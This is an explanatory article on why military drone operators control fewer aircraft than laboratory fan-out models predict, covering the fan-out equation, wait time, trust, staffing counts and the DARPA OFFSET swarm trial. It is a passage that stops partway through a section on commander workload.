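# Why military drone operators control fewer aircraft than experiments predict

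## What fan-out predicts and what armed forces staff

Military drones, also called unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), are uncrewed aircraft that people fly or supervise remotely over a radio or satellite link. Engineers and psychologists have long studied fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control at once with acceptable performance. Fan-out in laboratory experiments is often well above the number of aircraft that armed forces assign to each operator. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulations in which one operator controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft.

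The US Air Force staffs in the other direction. Its MQ-9 Reaper is an armed reconnaissance drone with a wingspan of 20 metres, and the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, current as of January 2025, lists a crew of two for each one: a pilot who flies the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator who runs the cameras and guides the weapons. Ukraine's cheap drones need fewer hands, but the ratio still stops at one to one. Richard Drake writes in a guest commentary of 2026, RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, that most of them have one operator each. (RUSI is the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London.)

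Span of control is the number of vehicles one operator actually controls in a given force or trial. The table compares it with the laboratory range and counts only the people at the controls at any one time.

| Setting | Date | Aircraft and people at one moment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | Cited in 2008 | 1 to 12 aircraft, one operator | Cummings and Mitchell |
| US Air Force Reaper | January 2025 | 1 aircraft, two crew members | U.S. Air Force |
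| Cheap drones in Ukraine | 2026 | Usually 1 aircraft, one operator | Guest commentary for RUSI |

The laboratory row starts at 1, so its low end overlaps with Ukrainian practice. The simulations differed in how much of the work the software did, and the figure of 12 comes from those where it did more. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) gives an even wider range for robots of all kinds, from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. The Reaper's ratio of aircraft to operators is low by comparison but not abnormal.

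The Ukrainian row has the weakest support of the three. It rests on one sentence in an opinion piece, whose author has led Anduril UK, a defence technology company, since 2023, according to his RUSI profile, *Dr Richard Drake*. FlightGlobal reports that the company aims to perfect "one-to-many" autonomy, the remedy his commentary recommends, so he gains if readers come to see one-to-one control as a problem.

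The claim is still probably right, because it fits other accounts. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, calls first-person-view drones the "infantry" of Ukraine's drone force. Their pilots wear goggles and steer by video from the aircraft, which makes it hard to fly a second one at the same time. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, another RUSI article, reports that swarms (groups of vehicles whose software divides the work among them) have appeared in live-fire trials but not on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Some Ukrainian units do give one operator several drones, but they are exceptions.

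Armed forces can also use large numbers of drones under one-to-one control, because a pilot who flies one at a time can still use up many in a month. Molloy puts Ukraine's monthly consumption at roughly 10,000 drones in 2024 and more than 200,000 on average in 2025.

### The fan-out equation

Most predictions of large spans of control go back to a short calculation that Olsen and Goodrich (2003), computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed for ground robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. A robot works well right after an instruction, but if its user looks away, its effectiveness falls as it drifts, meets an obstacle or reaches the end of its instructions. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot takes to fall to a chosen minimum level of effectiveness. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to acceptable performance.

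Each robot therefore goes round a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it occupies the operator for IT of that. Olsen and Goodrich call the fraction IT/(NT + IT) the robot's attention demand. A robot that takes up a tenth of a person's time leaves room for nine more like it, so fan-out is the attention demand turned upside down:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly its route for 600 seconds before it needs help, and an operator needs 60 seconds to give that help, fan-out is 600/60 + 1 = 11. The operator spends 60 seconds on each drone in turn and finishes with the eleventh after 660 seconds. By then the first drone has flown unattended for 600 seconds and needs help again. The "+ 1" in the formula counts the drone the operator is helping while the other ten fly unattended.

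Small changes in either input change fan-out a lot. If each intervention takes two minutes instead of one, fan-out drops from 11 to 6. If interventions still take one minute but the drone needs help after four minutes on its own, fan-out drops to 5. If the operator must steer continuously, neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is 1, however good the operator is.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a slightly different formula, dividing activity time by interaction time. Activity time is the time a robot makes effective progress after a command. It includes neglect time plus whatever part of the interaction the robot spends working. A car keeps moving while the driver steers, so the overlap is complete and the result is the same as in the formula above. Because the car has almost no neglect time, one person drives one car. A factory robot stands idle during set-up, so there is no overlap,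 but it then runs for days or months and its fan-out is very high. For the drone in the example, fan-out is 11 with full overlap and 10 with none, a difference that hardly matters compared with errors in the two times.

High fan-out depends on supervisory control, in which automation steers the aircraft while the human sets goals and steps in when needed. Under manual control, the operator flies the aircraft, which leaves less attention for planning. Cummings and Mitchell built a simulator that illustrates supervisory control. Four drones set off with their targets and routes already planned. The operator watched their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected came up, and gave the commands to arm and fire, but did not steer the drones by hand.

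The formula cannot give a number below 1, since neglect time cannot be negative, so it cannot account for the Reaper, which has two people operating one aircraft. A likely reason is that a Reaper mission involves more than one task. An autopilot may be able to hold an aircraft on a steady path for a long time without help, but a camera that has to stay on a moving car may need correcting every few seconds. The shorter of these two neglect times determines how many aircraft the crew can manage. An experiment that tests only navigation will therefore produce a larger fan-out than one in which the operator must also find, follow and identify things on the ground.

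### What has to be true for the formula to hold

The formula treats all the vehicles as identical, with one neglect time and one interaction time. This fits eleven copies of the same drone doing the same kind of task. In a mixed group, these times vary between vehicles, and the operator also has to remember which machine does what.

The fan-out model also assumes that the vehicles' tasks are independent, so trouble with one vehicle does not create work on another. This assumption suits robots searching separate rooms, but it fits less well when one drone finds a target, a second confirms it and a third attacks, because a delay to the first holds up the other two.

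Neglect time also can't be measured until someone chooses a threshold, the lowest acceptable performance. A researcher may be content if a simulated robot keeps moving towards its goal, while a commander may want an unbroken view of one house. The same aircraft with the same software has a shorter neglect time under the commander's standard, and so a lower fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach an obstacle, even though nothing about it has improved.

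The formula assumes that the operator never makes a vehicle wait. According to Whetten and colleagues, this means the person turns to each robot exactly when it reaches the lower threshold, leaves it exactly when it reaches the upper one, and is never distracted in between. They call this a severe limitation because real operators rarely behave that way. Cummings and Mitchell added wait time to the equation for the same reason, and they describe even their more cautious version as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not a forecast.

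Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing which one to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out how to solve its problem, and entering the command. The first part grows as robots are added, and the second grows as their situations become more varied. So the formula overestimates fan-out at the large numbers people often quote. An estimate of 11 drones based on 60-second interactions is too high if the 60 seconds was measured with 3 drones, because interactions take longer with 11.

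Olsen and Wood also had trouble measuring neglect time. They placed a simulated robot at a random spot, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently longer than those in actual use. Videotapes of the sessions showed that users redirected the robot when they saw a dead end coming, and gave it shorter tasks than it could have managed because they did not trust it with small problems. A maker who times a drone on its own and puts the result into the equation will likewise always overestimate its neglect time. Olsen and Wood switched to timing robots while real users controlled them, which gave a better fit.

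Olsen and Goodrich's method of measuring fan-out also deserves some caution. They gave a user more robots than anyone could reasonably manage, counted how many were active at regular intervals, and took the average as the fan-out. This was fair in their simple test world, where a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal, but in a more complicated mission a drone can move without achieving anything. The alternative is to add vehicles one at a time until the results stop improving. Olsen and Goodrich consider that more realistic, but it takes a great many trials.

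The equation is still useful for comparing control interfaces, which is why Olsen and Wood developed it. They wanted to hold the robots and the task fixed, change the screen, and see whether people could keep more robots busy. The assumptions do little harm in that comparison because they apply equally to both screens. They do more harm when a planner uses the output to decide how many drones to assign to a soldier.

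Some evidence also suggests that a team should not run at its maximum fan-out even if it can. Whetten and colleagues had 48 paid novices search simulated buildings for bombs, 16 of them alone and 32 in pairs. In the simpler version, with six robots, a person working alone kept 3.47 of them active on average, and a person in a pair kept 2.19. In the harder version, which had 14 robots and added buried mines, members of pairs answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and they reported less mental effort. The second person added little to the search for mines: a pair found about 30 (twice the reported average per person), against 28 for one person alone. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to the remaining mines becoming harder to find, and they argue that the pairs had capacity to spare. The groups were small and the participants were not soldiers,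 but the experiment suggests that operators who control fewer aircraft than the theoretical limit may be better able to answer the radio.

### Three ways to count the people behind one drone

Even with a perfect estimate of fan-out, comparing it with military staffing would require care, because "people per drone" can mean at least three quantities, which range from 2 to about 180 for the Reaper.

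The narrowest is the one in the table: vehicles per operator at one moment. This is the only one of the three that fan-out predicts. With a pilot and a sensor operator on one aircraft, the Reaper scores half an aircraft per person. It can score lower. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) adds a mission coordinator "when required", and Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, an article from the Air Force wing that flew many of these missions, describes a team of three as the normal arrangement, with an intelligence coordinator beside the other two. (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft, the Air Force's preferred term.)

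The next measure is the number of crews per orbit. An orbit is one drone position that a force keeps filled around the clock. The US Air Force has called it a combat air patrol and, more recently, a combat line. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, defines a combat line as the capability to keep a near-continuous 24-hour flight presence over a region, including the flights there and back. GAO counted 33 Air Force combat lines in 2008 and 60 in 2015.

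No crew can work day and night, so each orbit needs several. The crew ratio is the number of complete crews assigned to each aircraft or orbit, including those off shift. GAO's *Air Force* (2014) found that the service had set an optimum ratio for some units in 2008 without counting all of their tasks, and had then operated below even that ratio. The Air Force had warned in its guidance that low ratios reduce combat capability and harm flight safety, but it had not set a minimum. In November 2015 it set a minimum of ten two-person crews, or 20 pilots and sensor operators, for each combat line, and it wrote this into its manpower standard in March 2017.

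The widest count is staffing per orbit, which covers everyone needed to keep the orbit filled. It includes the support tail, the people who launch, recover, repair, arm and connect the drones or analyse what they record. Clausen counts more than 30 Air Force career fields supporting the patrols, including weather forecasting. The most startling numbers in public debate come from this count. In a commentary, for instance, Drake writes that older drones require up to 150 to 200 people "to man each one", but he cites no source.

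Official figures fall within his range. Before 2009, each patrol took roughly 180 airmen and several aircraft, according to an Air Force release quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A separate item in the magazine, *Apples and Oranges*, puts the figure at about 170 for a patrol by Reapers or the smaller MQ-1 Predator, and around 260 for the high-flying Global Hawk. Both items predate the Predator's retirement in early 2018, so neither gives a current staffing figure.

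The 170 or 180 people are also the staff for an orbit, not for the single drone Drake describes. An orbit uses several aircraft, so the number of people per drone is much smaller. His 150 to 200 people also can't be compared with his one operator per cheap drone in Ukraine, because the first figure includes mechanics and targeting staff and the second covers only the person at the controls. Counting only people at the controls, a Reaper has two and a small Ukrainian drone has one.

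Even if better automation doubled the span of control, it would reduce total staffing only slightly. Suppose new software let every Reaper crew fly two aircraft at once with no loss of quality. The crew ratio would fall from ten crews per orbit to five, which would remove ten of the 170 or 180 people who staff each orbit, or about 6 percent. This estimate is rough because it combines a crew ratio from 2015 with older staffing totals, but no plausible correction would make the reduction large.

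*Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that drones had lower personnel and operating costs than crewed aircraft doing the same surveillance work, both per aircraft and per flying hour, despite their large support staff. Commanders responded by asking for more drones, and total personnel did not fall.

### Six explanations for the gap

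At least in the United States, a lack of interest in reducing staff probably does not explain why the basic crew is still two people for one Reaper. The Air Force was short of crew members, so it had good reason to want one crew to fly two aircraft if it could do so safely. GAO reported that in September 2019 the service had 1,320 active-duty pilots for its attack drones against 1,652 authorized positions, a shortfall of 20 percent. The shortfall among sensor operators was 28 percent, and the service was paying pilots retention bonuses of up to $35,000.

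Six explanations are worth weighing, and more than one of them may be true:

- Human attention runs out sooner than the fan-out equation implies, because vehicles wait while the operator is busy or has not noticed that they need help.
- The experiments and trials with the highest numbers, including a field trial with about a hundred robots, left out much of the work that a military operation involves.
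- Most of the people behind a large drone work shifts, repair aircraft, run communications or study images, and a wider span of control would not replace them.
- Decisions about whether to strike take time and tie several people to a single aircraft while they last.
- Jamming and lost links force operators to step in more often, or to fly by hand, just when the automation was supposed to free them.
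- Armed forces hold the ratio down on purpose, out of caution and because they want an identifiable person to answer for each aircraft and each weapon.

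## Limits of human attention

The original fan-out equation assumes that no vehicle ever has to wait for its operator. If vehicles actually wait a long time, the early predictions were too high because they assumed a flawless operator, while armed forces have to staff with ordinary ones.

### How waiting lowers fan-out

Cummings and Mitchell start from a claim about human thinking. People can switch quickly between tasks, but they can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two drones need a decision at about the same moment, one of them has to wait. They divide the delays into three kinds:

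- Queues. The operator knows that a drone needs help but is still working on another one.
- Lost situation awareness. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator who loses it does not realize that a drone needs help, and the delay can last from seconds to minutes. Overload can cause this, but so can boredom or complacency when there is little to do.
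- Decision time inside the interaction. The operator has turned to the drone but is still working out what to tell it. These delays are short and frequent when someone steers by hand, and can be long when the drone needs a whole new mission.

Interaction time (IT) already includes the decision time. Cummings and Mitchell add the other two delays together as wait time (WT) and put it in the denominator, next to interaction time:

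FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Fan-out can be read as the fleet size at which, on average, one drone is below the acceptable standard at any moment. In the original equation, a drone is below standard for IT seconds out of every NT + IT, where NT is neglect time, so the fleet size is (NT + IT)/IT. If the drone also has to wait, it is below standard for IT + WT seconds out of every NT + IT + WT, so the fleet size is (NT + IT + WT)/(IT + WT), which simplifies to the revised equation.

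The drone in the earlier example flew for 600 seconds before it needed 60 seconds of help, which gave a fan-out of 11. If it also waits 60 seconds for that help, fan-out falls to 600/120 + 1 = 6. Longer waits reduce fan-out more slowly, to 4.3 at two minutes and 3 at four minutes.

Wait time also grows with the fleet, so a planner can't measure it once and reuse the number. Suppose each drone in the example runs for an average of 600 seconds before it needs help, helping it takes an average of 60 seconds, and the operator always notices at once. A textbook queueing calculation with random (exponentially distributed) times then gives an average wait of 19 seconds with four drones, 38 seconds with six and 129 seconds with eleven, which is about twice as long as it takes to help a drone. With those waits, the revised equation gives a limit of between six and seven drones, even though the operator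 overlooks nothing. The calculation assumes that the drones get into trouble independently, and a jammer that cuts several links at once would make the queues longer.

Cummings and Mitchell mention another reason to stay below the theoretical limit. In several earlier studies, operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The original equation assumes the operator is busy every second. In the running example, a ceiling of 70 percent would reduce the limit from eleven drones to seven.

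### Drones that wait because nobody has noticed

To measure how long operators keep drones waiting in practice, Cummings and Mitchell recruited 12 people to supervise the four simulated drones described earlier, which had to attack air defences within set time windows. Nine of the 12 were active-duty officers or members of a reserve officer training corps. Nine had some piloting experience, averaging 120 flight hours, but none had operated drones on real missions. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to complete a practice scenario with no more than two replanning or targeting mistakes.

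Each participant then completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Threat areas could appear, move or grow while the drones were on their way. The participants also had to answer questions from a simulated superior officer in a chat window.

The experiment compared four levels of decision support, with three participants at each:

- Manual: a text table listed each drone's arrival times and deadlines and the next action expected of the operator.
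- Passive: the same information appeared as a colour-coded timeline covering the next 15 minutes.
- Active: the software also flagged periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and recommended changes to the schedule.
- Superactive: the software used management by exception, which means that it announced an action and carried it out unless the human vetoed it in time. It armed and fired the weapons itself when the simulation's rules of engagement allowed, and the operator had 30 seconds to stop it.

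Lost awareness caused the longest waits, averaging 263.7 seconds. That was more than twice the combined averages for waits in queues (35.0 seconds) and decision time during the interaction (81.5 seconds). Some participants forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. Lost awareness accounted for 63 percent of the total delay in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

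Queues did not cause most of the delay, so a quicker interface would be a partial remedy. It would let operators finish with one drone and get to the next sooner, but it would do much less for a drone whose trouble the operator has not noticed.

Using data from the harder session, Cummings and Mitchell calculated that the waits lowered the predicted number of drones by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the decision support. The same cuts would reduce the eleven drones in the running example to about four to seven, though the percentages come from one simulation and may not apply to others.

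The 36 percent drop came with management by exception, which should have helped the most. The software handled the arming and firing, but the operator still had to check that each shot was appropriate, reroute drones around new threats and get them to the right targets on time. Automation had removed much of the predictable work, but a loss of awareness does the most harm in the unpredictable work that remained.

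The active level's recommendations were meant to spread the work out, but participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Accepting a recommendation sometimes fixed one conflict but created another. In the harder session, participants at the active level had significantly longer queues than those using management by exception. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that the active-level participants were not effectively controlling their four drones.

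These comparisons between levels are unreliable because each level had only three participants. One slow or distracted participant could greatly change a level's average, and the standard deviation for lost awareness (239.7 seconds) was nearly as large as the mean. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the small sample limits how far the results generalize. The finding that lost awareness caused more delay than queues is more reliable because it uses data from all 12 participants.

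Even so, the size of that difference depends on how it was measured. A wait counted as lost awareness when a drone needed attention and the participant was inactive, and activity was tracked through mouse clicks and time stamps. A participant studying the map without clicking would probably have looked the same as one who had noticed nothing, so some of the 263.7 seconds may have been thinking time.

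The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, to fit a strike that would normally last hours into half an hour. That packs problems closer together and probably lengthens the queues. But a 30-minute session is too short to reproduce the boredom of a long patrol, so the experiment could just as easily understate how much awareness operators lose. Every participant had four drones, so the drop of 36 to 67 percent is in a calculated limit, which nobody checked by adding drones until someone failed.

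The revised equation still leaves out some ways attention fails. CSIRO's *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025), a summary of a research paper by Australia's national science agency, lists five. An operator's awareness can come late, disappear, be wrong, be incomplete, or include more than the task requires. These failures can lead to missed or faulty actions as well as late ones. An operator who promptly sends the wrong drone home adds no wait time, so the equation would not account for the mistake.

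### How long operators think a drone can manage alone

Olsen and Wood noticed that people who did not trust their robots gave them shorter tasks than the robots could manage. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) build this into the model in *Fan-Out Revisited*. They argue that neglect time conflates how long a robot can work alone with how long the human estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound the further the human's estimate is from the robot's ability.

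The older equations show that fan-out falls whether an operator underestimates or overestimates how long a drone can fly alone. If the operator of the drone that can fly alone for 600 seconds returns to it after 240 seconds to be safe, the neglect time is in practice 240 seconds, and fan-out drops from 11 to 5. If the operator instead expects it to manage for 900 seconds, the drone needs help after 600 and waits another 300. The revised equation of Cummings and Mitchell then gives a fan-out of 600/(60 + 300) + 1, or about 2.7, so in this example returning five minutes late reduces fan-out more than returning six minutes early.

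Perkins and colleagues tested their model against the two most common fan-out models, both of which overestimated how many robots people could control. Such a test requires measuring the robot's ability and the human's estimate of it separately. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, describe two simulations they built for such research, both modelled on escape rooms. In the first, the player sends robots around a flat map to collect keys and open locks before time runs out. When instructing a robot, the player also estimates how long it will work independently. The robots travel at set speeds in straight lines, so the software can calculate the actual time.

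The player cannot watch all the robots continuously. The overview shows where the robots should be going according to the player's estimates, and the countdown timers use the same estimates, so the player can't immediately see when an estimate is wrong. The software counts how many robots are active each second. The second version adds walls, traffic and robots that plan their own routes. The player can give a robot several tasks in a row, and in some trials the robots send a message when they have nothing to do or cannot find a way through.

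*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) tested the new model in a new environment with more uncertainty, and it again predicted fan-out more accurately than the two older models. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), Perkins's doctoral dissertation at the University of West Florida, covers three experiments and calls the older models' predictions "overly optimistic". It finds that the number of robots a person can handle depends on how well the robots' abilities match the way the person divides attention among them, and that more autonomy alone is not enough. Commanding robots in groups lets an operator handle more of them, but with a poorer view of each robot and less control over it.

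The dissertation and the conference papers come from one small group of researchers, so they don't confirm each other independently. The new model's better fit is also not very surprising, since it uses a measurement of human behaviour that the older models left out. That measurement would be hard for a planner to obtain in advance. An engineer can time a drone on a test range, but an operator's estimate presumably depends on training and recent problems.

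The idea still helps explain why a more capable drone may not change staffing right away. If a software update doubles the time a drone can safely fly alone but its operators keep checking it as often as before, fan-out does not change. They may be right to keep checking while they are still learning how the new system fails, because trusting it too much in a real mission could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

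### Five, ten and fifteen drones

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) calculated a fan-out, an estimate of how many drones one operator can handle, and then watched experienced pilots work with fewer drones than that, about that many, and more. FleetScape is a mixed-reality interface for supervising drones that inspect buildings. The operator wears a headset and sees the drones moving through a miniature three-dimensional city, plus a flat map and a status board. The operator can leave a drone on autopilot, redraw its route or fly it by hand.

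The prediction came from timings in three trial runs. On average, each drone would need the operator every 263 seconds. Half the interventions would be launches after charging, which took about 5 seconds each. The rest would be route changes, at about 51 seconds, and manual flying after a collision warning or a loss of satellite positioning, at about 38 seconds. The weighted average intervention took 24.8 seconds, and 263 divided by 24.8 gives a fan-out of 10.6 drones per operator.

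Xu and colleagues had six pilots, five of them licensed, supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in varying order, for seven minutes each time. They paused every session three times, hid the display and asked how many drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop within the next minute. They also asked about the mission, such as which building the drones would finish next.

| Drones | Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | Inspection points covered per drone | Reported workload (1 to 10) |
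|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 39.6 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 38.2 | 5.83 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 32.1 | 6.33 |

Most of the loss of awareness happened between 5 and 10 drones, before the fleet reached the size the formula recommended. Output per drone hardly changed over that range, so a researcher who looked only at output would call ten drones a success, even though the pilot might not know which ones were in trouble. Pilots kept a much better grasp of the mission as a whole than of individual drones.

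Some of the apparent fall in output at 15 drones may have occurred because the drones were running out of points to inspect. The simulated buildings had 532 inspection points in total. If every point counts once, 15 drones could cover at most about 35 each, and they averaged 32.1.

With five drones, the pilots rearranged routes to finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, they mostly left the autopilot alone and reacted to alerts, and one said his priority had become keeping everything safe because he had no attention left for strategy. Most of the professional pilots considered five realistic for actual flights. One called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and said he would fly 15 only in a simulator. The unlicensed pilot preferred 15 because it covered the most ground.

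Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 drones as an upper bound that depends on reliable automation, and they consider five to ten more practical. The study can't establish whether the limit is closer to five or to ten, because it had only six pilots and their awareness scores varied widely. The test was also easy, since the pilots were inspecting buildings on a planned route and a drone that lost its positioning signal stopped and waited. Xu and colleagues expect that poor video, slow communications and higher stakes would lower the number, because each makes interventions longer or more frequent.

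The fleets in that study also stayed the same size throughout each session. On a real mission, drones drop out and replacements join, and an operator's workload seems to depend partly on what came before. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies with 16 and 18 participants. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flocking across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

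When the flock shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, participants generally found it as demanding as an unchanged flock of the same size, or more so. When it grew by two, they generally found it no more demanding, and sometimes less. Both effects disappeared when the flock changed by eight or more drones. Hunt and colleagues suspect that these larger changes made people start afresh. Small changes barely affected accuracy, but a sudden jump of eight or more drones made people worse at spotting which drone had gone.

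This might mean that taking two drones away from a struggling operator does not help as quickly as a supervisor would hope. Fan-out equations cannot account for this delay, because they treat someone who has just dropped from twelve drones to ten like someone who has had ten all along. The evidence is thin, though, because the participants were members of the public who only watched, the effects were modest, and seven-second clips are too short to show much about how long the extra strain lasts. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could do most of this kind of monitoring.

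### From a handful of drones to one

Several lines of evidence suggest that one person can supervise a handful of fairly autonomous drones. FleetScape's practical range is five to ten per person. The reductions that Cummings and Mitchell calculated would lower a capacity of eleven drones to between four and seven. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) notes that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight in Olsen and Wood's user studies.

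None of these figures is a fixed property of the human mind. Olsen and Wood suspected that their plateau depended heavily on the task, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* found no plateau in some tasks. A field trial with about a hundred robots also suggests that the limit varies. But when each drone occasionally needs a considered decision, there is good evidence for lowering the predicted number of drones per operator to account for human attention, though how much to lower it is less certain. This correction removes much of the gap between the laboratory and the field.

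The revised equation does not remove the rest of the gap. Perkins and colleagues say that in practice there is at most one robot per person, although their source is a 2005 paper on search and rescue. Among armed drones, the Reaper and most cheap Ukrainian drones are staffed this way. The revised equation, like the original, cannot give a result below one, however long the waits become. The result drops below two only when IT + WT is longer than NT, meaning that a drone spends more time waiting or getting help than working properly. The drone in the running example would have to wait more than nine minutes for every minute of help.

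A first-person-view drone easily meets that condition, but the original equation already predicted that an operator could control only one, so waiting and lost awareness don't help explain the limit. They matter for aircraft that can fly unattended for a while, and the revised equation still predicts that one operator can control several of those.

Limited attention may still explain why the Reaper has a second crew member, because one aircraft can create more work than one person can do. Experiments on dividing attention among several aircraft do not test whether one person can do all the work for a single aircraft.

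Limited attention leads to a ratio of exactly one drone per operator only if no drone may ever wait. In the running example, two drones sharing an operator who notices everything would both need help at the same moment about 1.6 percent of the time. An inspection company would probably accept that, but a commander whose drones carry weapons might not, and would then give each drone its own operator. In that case the limit comes from the commander's tolerance for risk, since one operator could have handled both drones the other 98.4 percent of the time.

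## What the largest field trial showed and left out

In the experiments described so far, the operator had to attend to each drone separately, and the practical limit was about five to ten. In November 2021, two industry teams each gave one person command of roughly a hundred or more robots, some flying and some on wheels, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran the exercise as the last of six in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), the agency started the programme in 2017 and envisioned small infantry units working with large teams of air and ground robots. Raytheon BBN led one team, with a system called CCAST, and Northrop Grumman led the other, with a system called RISE. Janes, a defence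 publisher, reported beforehand that both teams would try to have one operator control more than 200 vehicles.

The best evidence on how the people coped is *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* by Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023). They measured the workload of CCAST's two commanders and concluded emphatically that one person can supervise such a swarm. All three work for organizations that helped build CCAST.

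### One order for many vehicles

A CCAST commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model on a table, and gave orders with two hand controllers. The commander did not steer the vehicles and usually did not pick them.

The team did much of the work before the mission, writing a plan and testing it in simulation. The plan combined "tactics", ready-made jobs such as inspecting the outside of a building, cordoning off an area or exploring a set of rooms, with "signals", virtual buttons that each started a batch of tactics. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. DARPA's briefing slides on the programme made the same comparison, with the mission as the game and the tactics as plays.

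Once the commander sent a signal, a program called the dispatcher looked for vehicles near the job with the right camera or payload. Each vehicle then planned its own route. A drone with a low battery could hand its task to another and fly back to the launch area. If the vehicles found something the plan didn't cover, the commander created a new tactic and could assign it to specific vehicles or a group, or let the dispatcher choose.

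Group orders can increase fan-out. In the running example, one operator could handle eleven drones. If the same 60 seconds of work gives orders to ten drones at once, the operator can handle eleven groups, or 110 drones. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) describe the Northrop Grumman system in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* and argue that giving one command to many robots spreads the interaction time across all of them. At the start of one mission, their operator used nine tactics and 14 shapes sketched on a map to send out every available vehicle.

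The calculation holds only while the group behaves as a unit. A drone stuck behind another needs individual help, and the old equation applies again to that drone. This happened regularly at Fort Campbell, where launching dozens of vehicles together left many of them blocked. When they could not clear the jam themselves, the commander had to nudge them or send them home.

Both CCAST commanders said that choosing vehicles one by one raised their workload. One called it tedious and error-prone, and said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. They had to do it whenever they could not trust the dispatcher to choose the right ones. The team often mixed simulated and physical vehicles, and the dispatcher would assign either kind to a job. A commander who wanted only simulated drones therefore had to select them by hand in the launch area, knowing that a mistake could send a physical one up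 near the safety crew.

### How many vehicles one person commanded

C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones. Oregon State University's article mentions up to 250 vehicles at once during the project.

Adams and colleagues published shift records with more modest figures. CCAST ran twenty shifts at the exercise, each lasting between one and three and a half hours, and the researchers collected workload data in twelve. Rain moved four of those twelve to a hotel conference room, where the commander had only simulated vehicles. In the main outdoor shifts, from 14 to 17 November, the physical fleet ranged from 81 to 93 vehicles, although the breakdown for the top figure (8 ground robots and 78 drones) adds up to 86. The team added between 30 and 125 simulated vehicles.

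Those counts also include vehicles that sat in the launch area. On 16 November the team set out 91 physical vehicles, and in the first 35 minutes the commander deployed 74 of them, many of them more than once. The total reached 103 different vehicles after the team added 30 simulated ones. Simulated vehicles were easier to command than real ones because, in this system, they always carried out their tasks and never got blocked.

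CCAST's largest shift came on the afternoon of 18 November, with 140 physical vehicles in the launch area and 50 simulated ones to follow. Its two commanders split their part of the town into western and eastern halves and together deployed 110 different vehicles. Only one commander wore sensors, and none of the resulting 1,046 workload estimates showed overload. That commander said sharing the job lowered the workload, but the other said it raised the workload because they had to talk more and work out whose order had caused what. No other shift in the published records had as many as 130 physical vehicles, so the records do not support C4ISRNET's account of one operator controlling 130.

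Taranta and colleagues report that one operator on Northrop Grumman's team controlled 174 physical vehicles at the same time, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They did not measure that person's workload, and the mission was narrower than DARPA had planned. The ground robots could not steer precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly stayed in the opening phase, deploying the swarm and scouting the town. Taranta and colleagues say that more capable robots would have required more tactics, because the team would also have coordinated assaults and secured buildings.

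### How often the commanders were overloaded

Adams and colleagues fitted each CCAST commander with a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds an algorithm combined these readings into an estimate of overall workload on a scale from 0 to 100, and any value of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes an experimenter also asked the commanders to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue.

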